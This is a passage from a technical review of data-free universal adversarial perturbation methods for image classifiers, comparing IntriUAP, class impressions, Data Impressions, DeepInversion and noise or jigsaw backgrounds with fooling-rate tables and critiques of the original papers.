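A uniform input (1, 1, 1, 1) gives all zeros. The striped input (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (2, −2, 2, −2), which is twice as long, and no input is amplified more. A filter that detects edges is thus most sensitive to fine stripes, which also change every pixel by the maximum amount allowed. Yan and Tian's matrix for two-dimensional images wraps around in the same way. Real networks usually pad the border with zeros, which changes the matrix entries for pixels near the border.

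Batch normalization rescales each channel, meaning the output of one filter across the whole image. During training the scale depends on the current batch of images, but a finished network uses stored values:

output = γ × (input − μ) / √(variance + a small constant) + β

The mean μ and the shift β cancel when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer acts on a perturbation as a diagonal matrix with entries γ/√(variance + constant). Every position in a channel has the same entry, so all patterns confined to the channel with the largest entry are amplified equally. A batch normalization layer therefore has no unique top singular vector, and its vₖ depends on which of these vectors the software returns.

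Write δₖ for the change that reaches layer k, with δ₁ = δ. The objective is then:

maximize Σₖ |⟨δₖ, vₖ⟩| subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

The brackets stand for the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Since vₖ has length 1, this measures how much of δₖ points along vₖ. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute vₖ for every linear layer.
2. Choose an input x made of noise, and a starting pattern δ.
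3. Pass the change through the layers, using δₖ₊₁ = Wₖ(xₖ + δₖ) − Wₖ(xₖ).
4. Add up the inner products and take a gradient step that increases the sum.
5. Clip δ to the bound, and repeat from step 3 until the sum stops improving.

As written, step 3 contains no ReLU, and xₖ cancels out of it, so the choice of noise would not affect δₖ. But Yan and Tian report different fooling rates for different kinds of noise. Either their code includes the ReLUs, or the noise also sets the starting pattern, as another passage in their paper suggests.

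The objective also differs from the stated aim. Yan and Tian want each δₖ to point along vₖ, but doubling δₖ doubles its inner product without changing its direction. Layers with large perturbations can therefore dominate the sum, a problem that Mopuri and Garg avoided by taking logs. For a single layer with W = diag(3, 1), the objective gives (1, 0) and (1, 1) the same score of 1, although the second produces a longer output.

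### From an upper bound to an attack

The product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper limit on amplification, but there may be no input that reaches it. For example, if two layers are W₁ = diag(3, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 3), the product of their largest singular values is 9, but applying one after the other multiplies every input by exactly 3. The direction that the first layer amplifies most is the one that the second amplifies least, so no perturbation gets the largest amplification from both.

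Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already used such a product to bound a network's instability. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that a network reaches this bound only if each activation layer turns the most amplified output direction of one matrix into the top right singular vector of the next. If these directions are random and one singular value dominates each matrix, the network's maximum amplification falls below the bound by a factor of about π per activation layer, or roughly 100 for five linear layers. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, the singular vectors in real networks are not independent, so the factor of π is only a guide.

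Measurements on trained networks also show that the product bound far exceeds the amplification observed. For a small ten-layer network with two inputs, Scaman and Virmaux calculated a product bound of 19,248, but the largest amplification they found in a search over a fine grid of inputs was 17.1. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and found the product bound about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest amplification they observed. Amplification might be far greater near some unusual input, but an attacker needs perturbations that work on photographs.

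ReLUs account for part of the loss. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it cannot enlarge a change, but it removes any change to a unit that stays off. The Jacobian method takes this into account through its D matrices, at least for the photographs it uses and for small changes. IntriUAP has no photographs from which to determine which units are on.

The assumption that every nonlinear step has a constant of 1 also fails for some of the networks that Yan and Tian attack. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and when windows overlap, one value can be the largest in several of them. With 3-by-3 windows that move two positions at a time, a value can appear in four outputs, so *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) gives a constant of √4 = 2. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 have overlapping windows of this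 kind, but the VGG networks do not. The bound is easy to correct by multiplying in an extra factor for each such layer.

The product formula needs a larger change for skip connections, which ResNets use to add a block's input to its output. A linear block with a skip connection computes x + Wx. If W halves every input, the formula gives a bound of 0.5, but the block multiplies its input by 1.5, so the bound is false. The correct bound for one block is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of its inner layers. Scaman and Virmaux likewise add up contributions over paths where a network branches.

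Adding a residual block's input to its output can even cancel the direction that IntriUAP targets. For example, if W = diag(−1, 0.5), the top singular vector is (1, 0). But x + Wx maps (1, 0) to zero and (0, 1) to (0, 1.5). Yan and Tian acknowledge that residual blocks add complexity, but count ResNets among the networks that fit their theory.

Yan and Tian's theorem does not apply to vision transformers, because they do not meet its assumption. Standard dot-product attention multiplies quantities computed from the input by one another, so the amplification can keep growing as the input grows. Khromov and Singh note that these networks have no theoretical upper bound of this type. They are still vulnerable, as shown by the 26.01% that Kuvshinova and colleagues obtained with Jacobians.

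A large change in the logits may not change the label. If the two highest logits are 5 and 3, adding 10 to both leaves the label unchanged, while lowering the first by 1.5 and raising the second by 1.5 changes it. A bound on amplification is more directly useful to a defender than to an attacker, because a defender can use it to prove that no perturbation below some size will change a label.

The optimizer could still find a useful compromise between the layers. The theory motivates the choice of vₖ, but experiments are needed to show whether that choice helps. A direct test would replace each vₖ with a random direction and leave everything else unchanged. Yan and Tian's main experiments do not include this test, so a high fooling rate could come as much from optimizing over many layers as from the singular vectors.

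### White-box results and partial access

IntriUAP reached white-box fooling rates of 94.03% on AlexNet, 93.40% on VGG-16, 92.28% on VGG-19, 65.47% on ResNet-152 and 60.42% on GoogLeNet. A separate breakdown by noise type gives at most 92.61% for AlexNet, which doesn't quite match the first figure. IntriUAP did worst on the two networks that branch, which is consistent with the objections above, but ResNet-152 has also been hard for other data-free methods to fool.

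Yan and Tian compare these figures with GD-UAP's published results. IntriUAP leads by 30 points on VGG-16 but trails GD-UAP's 71.44% on GoogLeNet by 11. Against the rerun of GD-UAP by Liu, Feng and colleagues, IntriUAP leads by about three points on VGG-16 and nearly 15 on GoogLeNet. Yan and Tian leave out TRM-UAP, which had already done slightly better than IntriUAP on VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

One of their tables also lists the 2018 singular-vector results under the wrong networks. It gives 52%, 60% and 44% for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, but these figures are for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

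Because the objective is a sum over layers, an attacker can leave out the later layers. Yan and Tian tested this by using only the first part of each target, which could be all an attacker has if the owner released only some of the weights. The table gives the fooling rates on the full network, in percent.

| Part used | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 81.35 | 57.95 | 73.51 | 40.65 |
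| First 50% | 90.01 | 67.10 | 78.62 | 56.20 |
| First 75% | 92.77 | 91.49 | 91.31 | 59.81 |
| All | 94.03 | 93.40 | 92.28 | 60.43 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of only 4% at half access. That matches the results for AlexNet, which loses 4.02 points, and GoogLeNet, which loses 4.23. But VGG-19 loses 13.66 points and VGG-16 loses 26.30, so the average over the four networks is about 12 points. Yan and Tian give no partial-access results for ResNet-152.

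They also define the percentages inconsistently. The abstract gives them as a share of the linear layers, while the description of the experiment gives them as a share of the parameters. The difference is large for VGG-16, whose three final fully connected layers hold roughly nine-tenths of its parameters. The first 25% of its parameters would include every convolutional layer, and going from 50% to 75% would only add more of one fully connected layer. It is hard to see why that would raise the fooling rate by 24 points.

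The results make more sense if the share refers to layers. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so the jump from 67.10% to 91.49% would come from adding layers 9 to 12, which are all convolutional. The last four layers, including the three fully connected ones, would add less than two percentage points.

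## Class impressions: images synthesized from the model

FFF, GD-UAP and IntriUAP have no images to label, so they cannot directly optimize a perturbation to change labels. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) solved this problem in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* by synthesizing images from the network's own weights. These images, called class impressions, are ones that the network confidently assigns to a chosen class. Their method, AAA, uses class impressions in place of training photographs to train a generator, a second network that outputs universal perturbations.

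The attack only requires images that the network classifies confidently, so they need not look like photographs. Mopuri and colleagues assume that a perturbation that changes the network's predictions for these images will also change its predictions for real photographs.

### From noise to a confident prediction

To make an impression of class c, AAA keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image x to raise that class's logit, s_c(x):

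1. Fill the image with random values between 0 and 255, and draw a stopping confidence at random between 0.55 and 0.99.
2. Apply small random changes: a rotation of up to 5 degrees, a rescaling by a factor between 0.95 and 1.025, a crop, a shift in colour, and noise between −10 and 10.
3. Compute the logit of class c, and take a gradient step on the pixels that raises it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network's probability for class c reaches the stopping confidence.

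The optimization uses the logit because the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 1, which gives the first a probability of 58%. Lowering the other two logits to −1 raises that probability to 91%, although the first logit is still 2. An image optimized for probability could contain evidence against the other classes and little for the chosen one.

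The random changes in step 2 rule out images that get their label only at one exact alignment of pixels. The added noise covers the same range as the perturbation. An impression that keeps its label under this noise makes the generator's task harder, because an unstructured pattern will not be enough to change the label.

The random stopping confidence imitates the way photographs vary in how easy they are to classify. Different starting noise also leads to different images. Mopuri and colleagues made ten impressions for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or 10,000 images in total, the same as the number of photographs Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used in 2016.

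### The generator and its two losses

The generator takes a list z of ten random numbers between −1 and 1 and enlarges it through five layers into a pattern the size of an image. A final function limits every value to between −1 and 1, and the method multiplies the result by 10, so the pattern always stays within the bound. Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator for each surrogate, using an equally weighted sum of two losses.

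The fooling loss is

L_f = −log( 1 − p_c(x + δ) )

where c is the label that the surrogate gives to the clean impression x, and p_c is its probability for that label after the generator's pattern δ is added. The loss is 4.61 when the probability is still 0.99 and 0.11 when it has fallen to 0.10.

The logarithm prevents confident predictions from stalling training. If the loss were just p_c, its gradient with respect to the logit would be p_c(1 − p_c), which is only 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99. With the logarithm, the gradient is p_c, or 0.99, so the images that the attack has barely affected influence the generator most.

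The fooling loss alone would allow the generator to ignore z and produce the same pattern every time. The diversity loss prevents this:

L_d = −Σ d( F(x + δᵢ), F(x + δⱼ) )

Here δᵢ and δⱼ are patterns generated from different z, F gives the surrogate's output probabilities, and d is the cosine distance, which is larger when two vectors point in more different directions. Both patterns are added to the same image, so any distance between the outputs comes from the patterns. Because the loss compares probabilities, it favors patterns that lead to different wrong labels over patterns that only look different. Members of the same group also used both losses to train the generator NAG on real photographs, as the survey by Chaubey and colleagues describes.

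Mopuri and colleagues tested VGG-F by adding ten generated patterns to the validation photographs and averaging the results. On average, 212 classes accounted for 95% of the predicted labels, compared with 173 for the 2016 method. They credit the diversity loss for the wider spread, but do not report results for a generator trained without it, and averaging over ten patterns could widen the spread by itself.

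Diversity matters more to a defender who wants varied training examples than to an attacker, who needs only one good pattern. Mopuri and colleagues retrained a network on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images as a defence. The fooling rate fell from 75.28% to 62.51%, but a new generator trained against the updated network raised it to 68.72%. Further rounds did not make the network much more robust.

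### Results against noise and real photographs

The table compares AAA with FFF and with the 2016 method that uses real photographs. The transfer columns give the average fooling rate, in percent, over the five networks other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | FFF, white-box | AAA, white-box | Photographs, white-box | FFF, transfer | AAA, transfer | Photographs, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
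| VGG-F | 81.59 | 92.37 | 93.7 | 39.0 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 80.92 | 89.04 | 93.3 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.44 | 75.28 | 78.9 | 40.6 | 55.2 | 42.9 |
| VGG-16 | 47.10 | 71.59 | 78.3 | 38.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |
| VGG-19 | 43.62 | 72.84 | 77.8 | 34.6 | 62.4 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.78 | 60.72 | 84.0 | 23.6 | 52.3 | 47.1 |

AAA's white-box rates average 77.0%, compared with 56.6% for FFF and 84.3% for the method that uses photographs. (One of the paper's tables gives AAA's average as 76.41% because it lists 69.45% for VGG-19, which is the rate at which the VGG-19 patterns fool VGG-16.) AAA is within seven points of the method that uses photographs on five of the six networks, but 23 points behind it on ResNet-152.

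When transferred to other networks, AAA's patterns average 56.1% and those from the 2016 method average 52.3%. The 2016 algorithm makes poor use of its photographs, so this difference doesn't show that synthesized images are better than photographs for building transferable patterns. SGA-UAP, a 2023 method that also uses real images, averages 63.9% over the 20 cross-network pairs that Lee and colleagues list, compared with 55.4% in AAA's own results for the corresponding pairs.

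AAA's lead over FFF does not measure the value of the impressions either, because AAA also replaced the loss and added a generator. GD-UAP's results give a better idea of what the impressions contribute. With only random noise as background and no synthesized images, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between FFF and AAA on VGG-16 and four-fifths on GoogLeNet.

GD-UAP with real photographs as background beat AAA by 2.5 points on CaffeNet and by six to eight points on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. GD-UAP's loss ignores labels, while AAA's directly optimizes for a change of label. If the direct loss is an advantage, as Mopuri and colleagues argue, class impressions must be noticeably worse training material than photographs.

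### Data Impressions: targets that mix classes

In *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021), Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues argued that class impressions vary too little because each one targets a single class. For each image, they instead chose a target probability for every class, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% deer, and synthesized the image so that the model outputs those probabilities.

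Random targets would be unrealistic, since few photographs look equally like a dog and a plane. Nayak and colleagues therefore estimate from the weights which classes resemble each other. A network computes the logit of class i by multiplying its last hidden features by a list of weights wᵢ, which acts as a template for the class. The similarity of two classes is the cosine between their templates:

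C(i, j) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

They rescale each row of this matrix to run from 0 to 1 and use row k, written αₖ, to draw targets for class k:

y ~ Dirichlet(β × αₖ)

A Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter per class, and a class's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all of them. If the row for "cat" were 1 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for plane, the average target would be 59% cat, 35% dog and 6% plane. The factor β leaves these averages unchanged but controls the spread. With a large β, every target is close to the average, while with a very small β, nearly all the probability in each target falls on one class. (The rescaling gives the least similar class a parameter of exactly 0, which the distribution does not allow, so a working version must add a small constant.)

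The last step starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the network's output matches the target:

minimize over x: cross-entropy( y, softmax( s(x) / τ ) )

The softmax function turns the logits s(x) into probabilities, and cross-entropy measures how far these are from y. Nayak and colleagues set the temperature τ to 20, so logit differences must be 20 times as large as usual to give the same probabilities. They made half of the images with β = 1 and half with β = 0.1.

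All ten class impressions for a class are optimized for the same target and differ mainly because of their starting noise and random changes. Data Impressions vary the target from image to image. One cat image may have to contain some evidence for "dog" and another some evidence for "deer", so the images cover more of the combinations found in photographs.

Nayak and colleagues checked the class similarities against those computed from real CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary correlation was 0.95 and the rank correlation was 0.62. Judging from the reported significance levels, these figures cover all 100 entries of the matrix, including the ten that compare a class with itself. Those ten entries are high in both matrices and inflate the ordinary correlation, so 0.62 is the more informative figure.

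Experiments with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, suggest that Data Impressions are more varied than class impressions. Across three datasets, small networks trained on Data Impressions were much more accurate than those trained on class impressions. Adding more class impressions also helped less than adding more Data Impressions, which would be expected if the extra class impressions mostly repeated the earlier ones.

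To make universal perturbations, Nayak and colleagues trained AAA-type generators on both kinds of image. The table gives white-box fooling rates, in percent. All three datasets contain small images in ten classes.

| Network and dataset | Class impressions | Data Impressions |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 90.18 | 94.23 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.29 | 96.37 |
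| LeNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.10 | 96.45 |

With ten classes of equal size, a pattern that turns every prediction into the same label changes about 90% of labels, since about 10% of the images already had that label. The class-impression results are close to this level. To exceed it, a pattern must also change the label of images that belonged to the dominant class. Data Impressions evidently helped with this, adding four or five points. Nayak and colleagues did not test universal perturbations on ImageNet or measure transfer to other networks. Their results therefore do not show whether the added variety would help where AAA is weakest.

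They also describe class impressions as the special case of Data Impressions in which β is very small. This is only roughly true. When β is tiny, a target drawn for "cat" puts nearly all its probability on one class, but that class is "cat" only 59% of the time in the example above. Their proof also assumes that raising a logit is the same as raising the class's probability, and AAA uses logits precisely because one can rise without the other.

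### What the synthesized images contain

Mopuri and colleagues write that class impressions contain natural-looking patterns scattered over the image in several orientations. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that Data Impressions look very different from the training data, although some contain visible parts of a bird, cat, car or deer. The images show which features the network responds to when it predicts a class, and these can differ from the features that people or other networks use. Neither method is meant to recover individual training pictures, which would raise privacy concerns.

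A model metamer is a synthesized image whose activations at some layer of a network match those of a natural image. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that people often could not recognize metamers made from a network's late layers. The metamers that people could recognize tended to be ones that other networks also recognized, which suggests that the unrecognizable metamers reflected peculiarities of the network used to make them.

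In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) measured how often other networks recognize images made from one network. They first used DeepDream, which raises the score of a chosen class while penalizing rough or extreme pixel values. ResNet-50 assigned every image made from its weights to the intended class. The table shows the percentage of images that four other ImageNet networks also assigned to the intended class, for DeepDream and for DeepInversion, Yin and colleagues' own method.

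| Network classifying the images | DeepInversion images | DeepDream images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 80.1 | 6.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 90.9 | 13.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 92.7 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 28.0 |

Agreement by chance would be about 0.1%, so even the DeepDream images contain some features that other networks also use to classify images. But most of the features that determined ResNet-50's classifications did not have the same effect on the other networks.

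DeepInversion uses a record of the training data inside the network. Batch normalization layers store the average and variance of each channel's values over the training images. The method adds a penalty when a batch of synthesized images has different statistics:

R = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − stored meanₗ‖₂ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x̂) − stored varianceₗ‖₂

Here x̂ is the batch of synthesized images, and μₗ and σₗ² are the means and variances of the channels at layer l. The penalty makes it harder to raise a class score with combinations of features that never occur in photographs. It needs no extra data, but Nayak and colleagues point out that it works only for networks with batch normalization layers, which the original AlexNet and VGG networks lack.

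Unrelated photographs could still be more useful than these more realistic images. Yin and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 to imitate the original. It reached 68.0% accuracy with 140,000 DeepInversion images and 72.3% with 127,000 photographs from COCO. Longer training with a different procedure raised the DeepInversion result to 73.8%, but Yin and colleagues give no matching figure for COCO.

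### Whether the perturbations overfit the surrogate

Lee and colleagues, who developed PSP-UAP, argue that methods such as AAA produce images that overfit the surrogate because they optimize the images against its outputs, and that the resulting perturbations transfer poorly. They make the same objection to AT-UAP-U, a 2022 method that runs attacks on random noise. The DeepDream results support the claim about overfitting, but the claim about transfer needs separate evidence, because an image that only one network recognizes could still help produce a perturbation that disturbs many networks.

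Lee and colleagues include AAA in their white-box comparison but not in their transfer tests. The next table shows AAA's 2018 results beside theirs. Each entry is the average fooling rate, in percent, over the four networks other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | AAA | AT-UAP-U | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (AAA) or AlexNet (others) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 44.3 | 66.5 |
| VGG-16 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 70.5 |
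| VGG-19 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 67.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 54.6 | 59.6 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 52.4 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 77.7 |
| Average transfer | 55.4 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
| Average white-box | 73.9 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 90.0 |

AAA has the lowest average transfer rate, but overfitting should also produce a large drop from the white-box rate, and AAA's drop is the smallest of the four. As a share of the white-box rate, AAA keeps 75% in transfer, compared with 67% for AT-UAP-U, 69% for TRM-UAP and 78% for PSP-UAP. TRM-UAP trains on artificial images that it does not fit to any class, so by Lee and colleagues' argument it should overfit less than AAA, but it keeps a smaller share. AAA's perturbations look weaker in general rather than unusually specific to the surrogate.

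The objection applies better to AT-UAP-U, at least on ResNet-152, where it beats TRM-UAP in the white-box test (73.15% to 67.46%) but transfers ten points worse. With AlexNet as the surrogate, however, AT-UAP-U transfers 17 points better than TRM-UAP.

These comparisons are rough, because AAA's figures come from older software and different trained copies of the networks. A better test would be to train the same generator separately on class impressions and on DeepInversion images from one surrogate, then compare the transfer rates. If overfitted images are the problem, the DeepInversion images should give clearly higher rates.

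Using several networks to make the images seems to help. Mopuri and colleagues synthesized impressions that raised the average logit across CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained one generator against all three. Its perturbations changed 68.52% of labels on three held-out networks, compared with 61.46% for the best generator built on a single network. The gain could come from the shared images, the shared fooling loss or both. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers optimized over several networks were easier to recognize than those from one, which supports the idea that the images contribute.

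Computing time is another obstacle to using better images. At the speed Yin and colleagues report, 10,000 DeepInversion images would take about 130 hours on one V100 graphics card, or 12 hours with a faster version that starts at low resolution. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) extends this kind of synthesis to vision transformers, for compressing and distilling models without their training data, and reports that earlier methods could need several hours for a few hundred images. Recent data-free attacks have used images that require no separate optimization, such as the crops in PSP-UAP and the jigsaw images in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*.

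## Artificial images as stand-ins for photographs

Class impressions require a separate optimization for every image, while random noise and patchworks of colour take almost no computation to make. These simpler images can also correct a mismatch in the first data-free methods, which optimized the perturbation as the network's only input, even though an attack adds it to an image.

A pattern with values from −10 to 10 is later added to photographs with values from 0 to 255. The first convolution is linear, so the pattern changes its output by the same amount whatever image it is added to. But from the first ReLU onwards, the photograph's much stronger signal can switch off the units that produced large activations when the pattern was the only input.

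### The range prior

GD-UAP's range prior addresses this by putting noise d behind the pattern. The loss keeps its earlier form, with d + δ as the input instead of δ:

L(δ) = −Σ_d log( ‖ℓ₁(d + δ)‖₂ × ‖ℓ₂(d + δ)‖₂ × … × ‖ℓ_K(d + δ)‖₂ ), with d ~ N(μ, σ)

The noise has the same mean μ as the training data, and 99.9% of its values fall between 0 and 255. If μ is in the middle of that range, the standard deviation σ is about 39. Mopuri and colleagues generate one noise image twice the size of the network's input and take random crops from it, with blurring and rotation for variety.

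The table gives GD-UAP's white-box fooling rates, in percent, for each background.

| Network | No background | Range prior | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 84.88 | 87.02 | 91.54 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 |
| VGG-16 | 45.47 | 63.08 | 77.77 |
| VGG-19 | 40.68 | 64.67 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 29.78 | 37.30 | 66.68 |

On VGG-16, as on GoogLeNet, the noise closed about half the gap between using no background and using training photographs. On ResNet-152 it closed only a fifth, so the lack of a realistic pixel range was not the main cause of the gap on that network.

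The 2016 method did not work with noise in the same range, probably because the decision boundaries around noise differ from those around photographs. GD-UAP's loss does not depend on decision boundaries, so the noise only has to switch the network's units on and off roughly as photographs do.

### Cosine-UAP and jigsaw images

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced Cosine-UAP, which works on the network's final scores but still needs no labels. It minimizes the cosine similarity between the logits with and without the perturbation:

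L(δ) = s(x) · s(x + δ) / ( ‖s(x)‖₂ ‖s(x + δ)‖₂ )

Here s(x) is the list of logits for a background x. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The method uses the network's own output for the clean background as the reference, so the images don't have to belong to any class.

Suppose the clean logits are (4, 3, 0). If the perturbation doubles them all, the cosine stays at 1, so making the network respond more strongly does not lower the loss. Changing the logits to (0, 3, 4) lowers the cosine to 0.36 and changes the label, but changing them to (4, −3, 0) lowers the cosine further, to 0.28, without changing the label.

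The loss is only a proxy for the fooling rate, but it works well. With training photographs as backgrounds, Cosine-UAP changed 90.2% to 97.4% of labels on five networks, after 1,000 steps that took about a minute on one graphics card. Zhang and colleagues also tried maximizing the similarity between the logits for the perturbation alone and the logits for the perturbed image. The fooling rate was then within six percentage points of the main version's on four networks, but on ResNet-152 it was 80.2%, compared with 90.2% for the main version.

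Zhang and colleagues tried using very few photographs before dropping them altogether. With 32 photographs, randomly cropped, flipped and rotated, the method still changed 93.5% of labels on VGG-16 and 91.8% on ResNet-50. The cropping and rotation often made the main object unrecognizable. Since the attack evidently worked without recognizable objects, they then tried images that contain none.

The jigsaw images are random patchworks of smooth regions, and the "frequency" of a jigsaw is how finely it is divided. In the main version the frequency varies from image to image, so some have a few large patches and others many small ones.

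Smooth regions matter because a network's filters combine neighbouring pixels. Averaging largely cancels independent noise, but it leaves the contrast of a single-colour patch intact. Noise with a standard deviation of 39 per pixel has a standard deviation of only 39/√49, or about 5.6, when averaged over a block of 7 by 7 pixels, which is less than the perturbation's own limit of 10. The range prior therefore gives individual pixels a realistic range, but a filter that responds to broad areas of light and dark receives something close to uniform grey.

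The next table gives white-box fooling rates, in percent, for Cosine-UAP with different backgrounds. "Flat" images have no variation within the picture.

| Background | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 82.6 | 40.3 | 72.3 | 64.4 | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Flat images | 80.0 | 39.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 29.9 | 62.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.5 | 48.7 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 49.9 | 67.9 |
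| Jigsaws, fixed frequency | 89.1 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 62.9 | 79.4 |
| Jigsaws, variable frequency | 91.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 65.4 | 84.1 |
| Training photographs | 96.5 | 90.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 94.2 |

On average, variable jigsaws closed about 60% of the gap between Gaussian noise and training photographs. On GoogLeNet, they came within three points of the photographs. ResNet-152 was again the exception, with jigsaws 25 points behind.

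A pattern optimized this way also works best at one image size. The VGG-16 pattern changed 89.48% of labels on images 224 pixels wide, but between 54% and 65% at four other widths from 112 to 336. When Zhang and colleagues resized the pattern at random during the optimization, the rate at the original size fell by about three percentage points, and the rates at the other sizes rose by three to ten.

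### Noise that the network assigns to a class

AT-UAP-U does use labels, but it creates the images for them in only a few steps. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, combine a universal attack with an ordinary attack on single images:

1. Start from a grey image with every pixel at 127.5, and add random values between −16 and 16.
2. Choose a label at random, and take ten gradient steps on the image that raise this label's logit.
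3. Add the universal perturbation δ, and take a gradient step on δ that lowers the same logit.
4. Repeat with a new batch of 32 images, for 1,000 iterations in all.

Written as a formula, the two attacks have opposite goals:

maximize over δ: E[ min over x* near x of L(x* + δ, y) ], where L(x, y) = −s_y(x)

The images from step 2 look meaningless to a person, but the network assigns them to the chosen class with high confidence. Li and colleagues argue that single-image attacks rely on fragile features, and that a universal pattern must contain stronger, more dominant features to override them. The artificial images serve much the same purpose as AAA's class impressions, but AAA prepares a fixed set of 10,000 in advance, while AT-UAP-U generates 32,000 during one run.

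The method also makes the images slightly harder as it goes, by raising the limit on the length of the change in step 2 from 14 to 20. The printed formula would lower this limit instead, because it uses the bound on δ where it should use the bound on the images. With that corrected, the limit reaches 20 after only 50 of the 1,000 iterations.

A second term in the loss favours perturbations that make the network respond to all perturbed images in the same way. Li and colleagues scale each image's logits to length 1, collect them as the columns of a matrix A, and use log det(AᵀA) as the term. For two images whose logits have cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², which falls towards zero as the responses align. Adding this term raised the fooling rates by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

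One experiment tested whether the single-image attack matters by replacing its images with a plain grey image or Gaussian noise of equal strength. The table gives the white-box fooling rates in percent.

| Background | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 56.80 | 24.27 | 30.56 | 27.75 | 19.47 |
| Plain grey image | 72.07 | 35.83 | 51.14 | 40.49 | 26.14 |
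| Attacked noise (AT-UAP-U) | 96.66 | 82.60 | 94.50 | 92.85 | 73.15 |

Li and colleagues conclude that noise and grey images lack useful features and variety. The loss probably also contributes to the large gap. Lowering the logit of a class is useful only if the image contains evidence for that class, and plain noise contains none for a randomly chosen label. Cosine-UAP's loss doesn't depend on such evidence, and the method reached 76.1% on VGG-16 with Gaussian noise, compared with 30.56% here.

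The attack in step 2 matters much less when real photographs are available. Li and colleagues also ran the method on training photographs, once with the single-image attack and once with Gaussian noise instead. The attack scored between 0.7 and 3 points higher than the noise did.

### Easier images first, and wider noise

TRM-UAP uses Gaussian noise and jigsaws as backgrounds. Liu and colleagues argue that the optimization has trouble converging if the images are complex from the start. They therefore begin with simple images and gradually increase the standard deviation of the noise and the frequency of the jigsaws. They also blur the borders between jigsaw pieces, since adjacent regions of a photograph seldom meet in a perfectly sharp line.

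Liu and colleagues ran ablations on the negative term and the choice of layers, but not on this curriculum. Cosine-UAP converged in 1,000 steps on jigsaws of mixed frequency without a curriculum, so at least one loss can handle complex backgrounds. The ratio of positive to negative activations may be harder to optimize, but Liu and colleagues report no results showing this.

Yan and Tian ran IntriUAP with three kinds of noise. The white-box fooling rates, in percent, were as follows.

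| Noise | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92.58 | 45.56 | 80.40 | 81.56 | 48.00 |
| Gaussian | 92.61 | 47.80 | 86.03 | 82.00 | 50.50 |
| Range prior | 91.60 | 60.42 | 93.40 | 92.14 | 65.47 |

The settings differ in the spread of their distributions as well as the shape. On the 0–255 scale, the uniform noise runs from 102 to 153, which gives a standard deviation of about 15. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 25.5, and the range prior, if it follows GD-UAP's rule, has one of 30 to 40. On every network except AlexNet, the fooling rate rose with the spread. The range prior also uses a separate mean for each colour channel, which could account for part of its lead.

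None of these backgrounds contains edges or objects, so the differences of 13 points on VGG-16 and over 17 on ResNet-152 must come from simpler properties such as contrast and colour. But the noise may have been IntriUAP's starting pattern, in which case the table compares starting points and gives little evidence about backgrounds.

### PSP-UAP: crops of the perturbation as images

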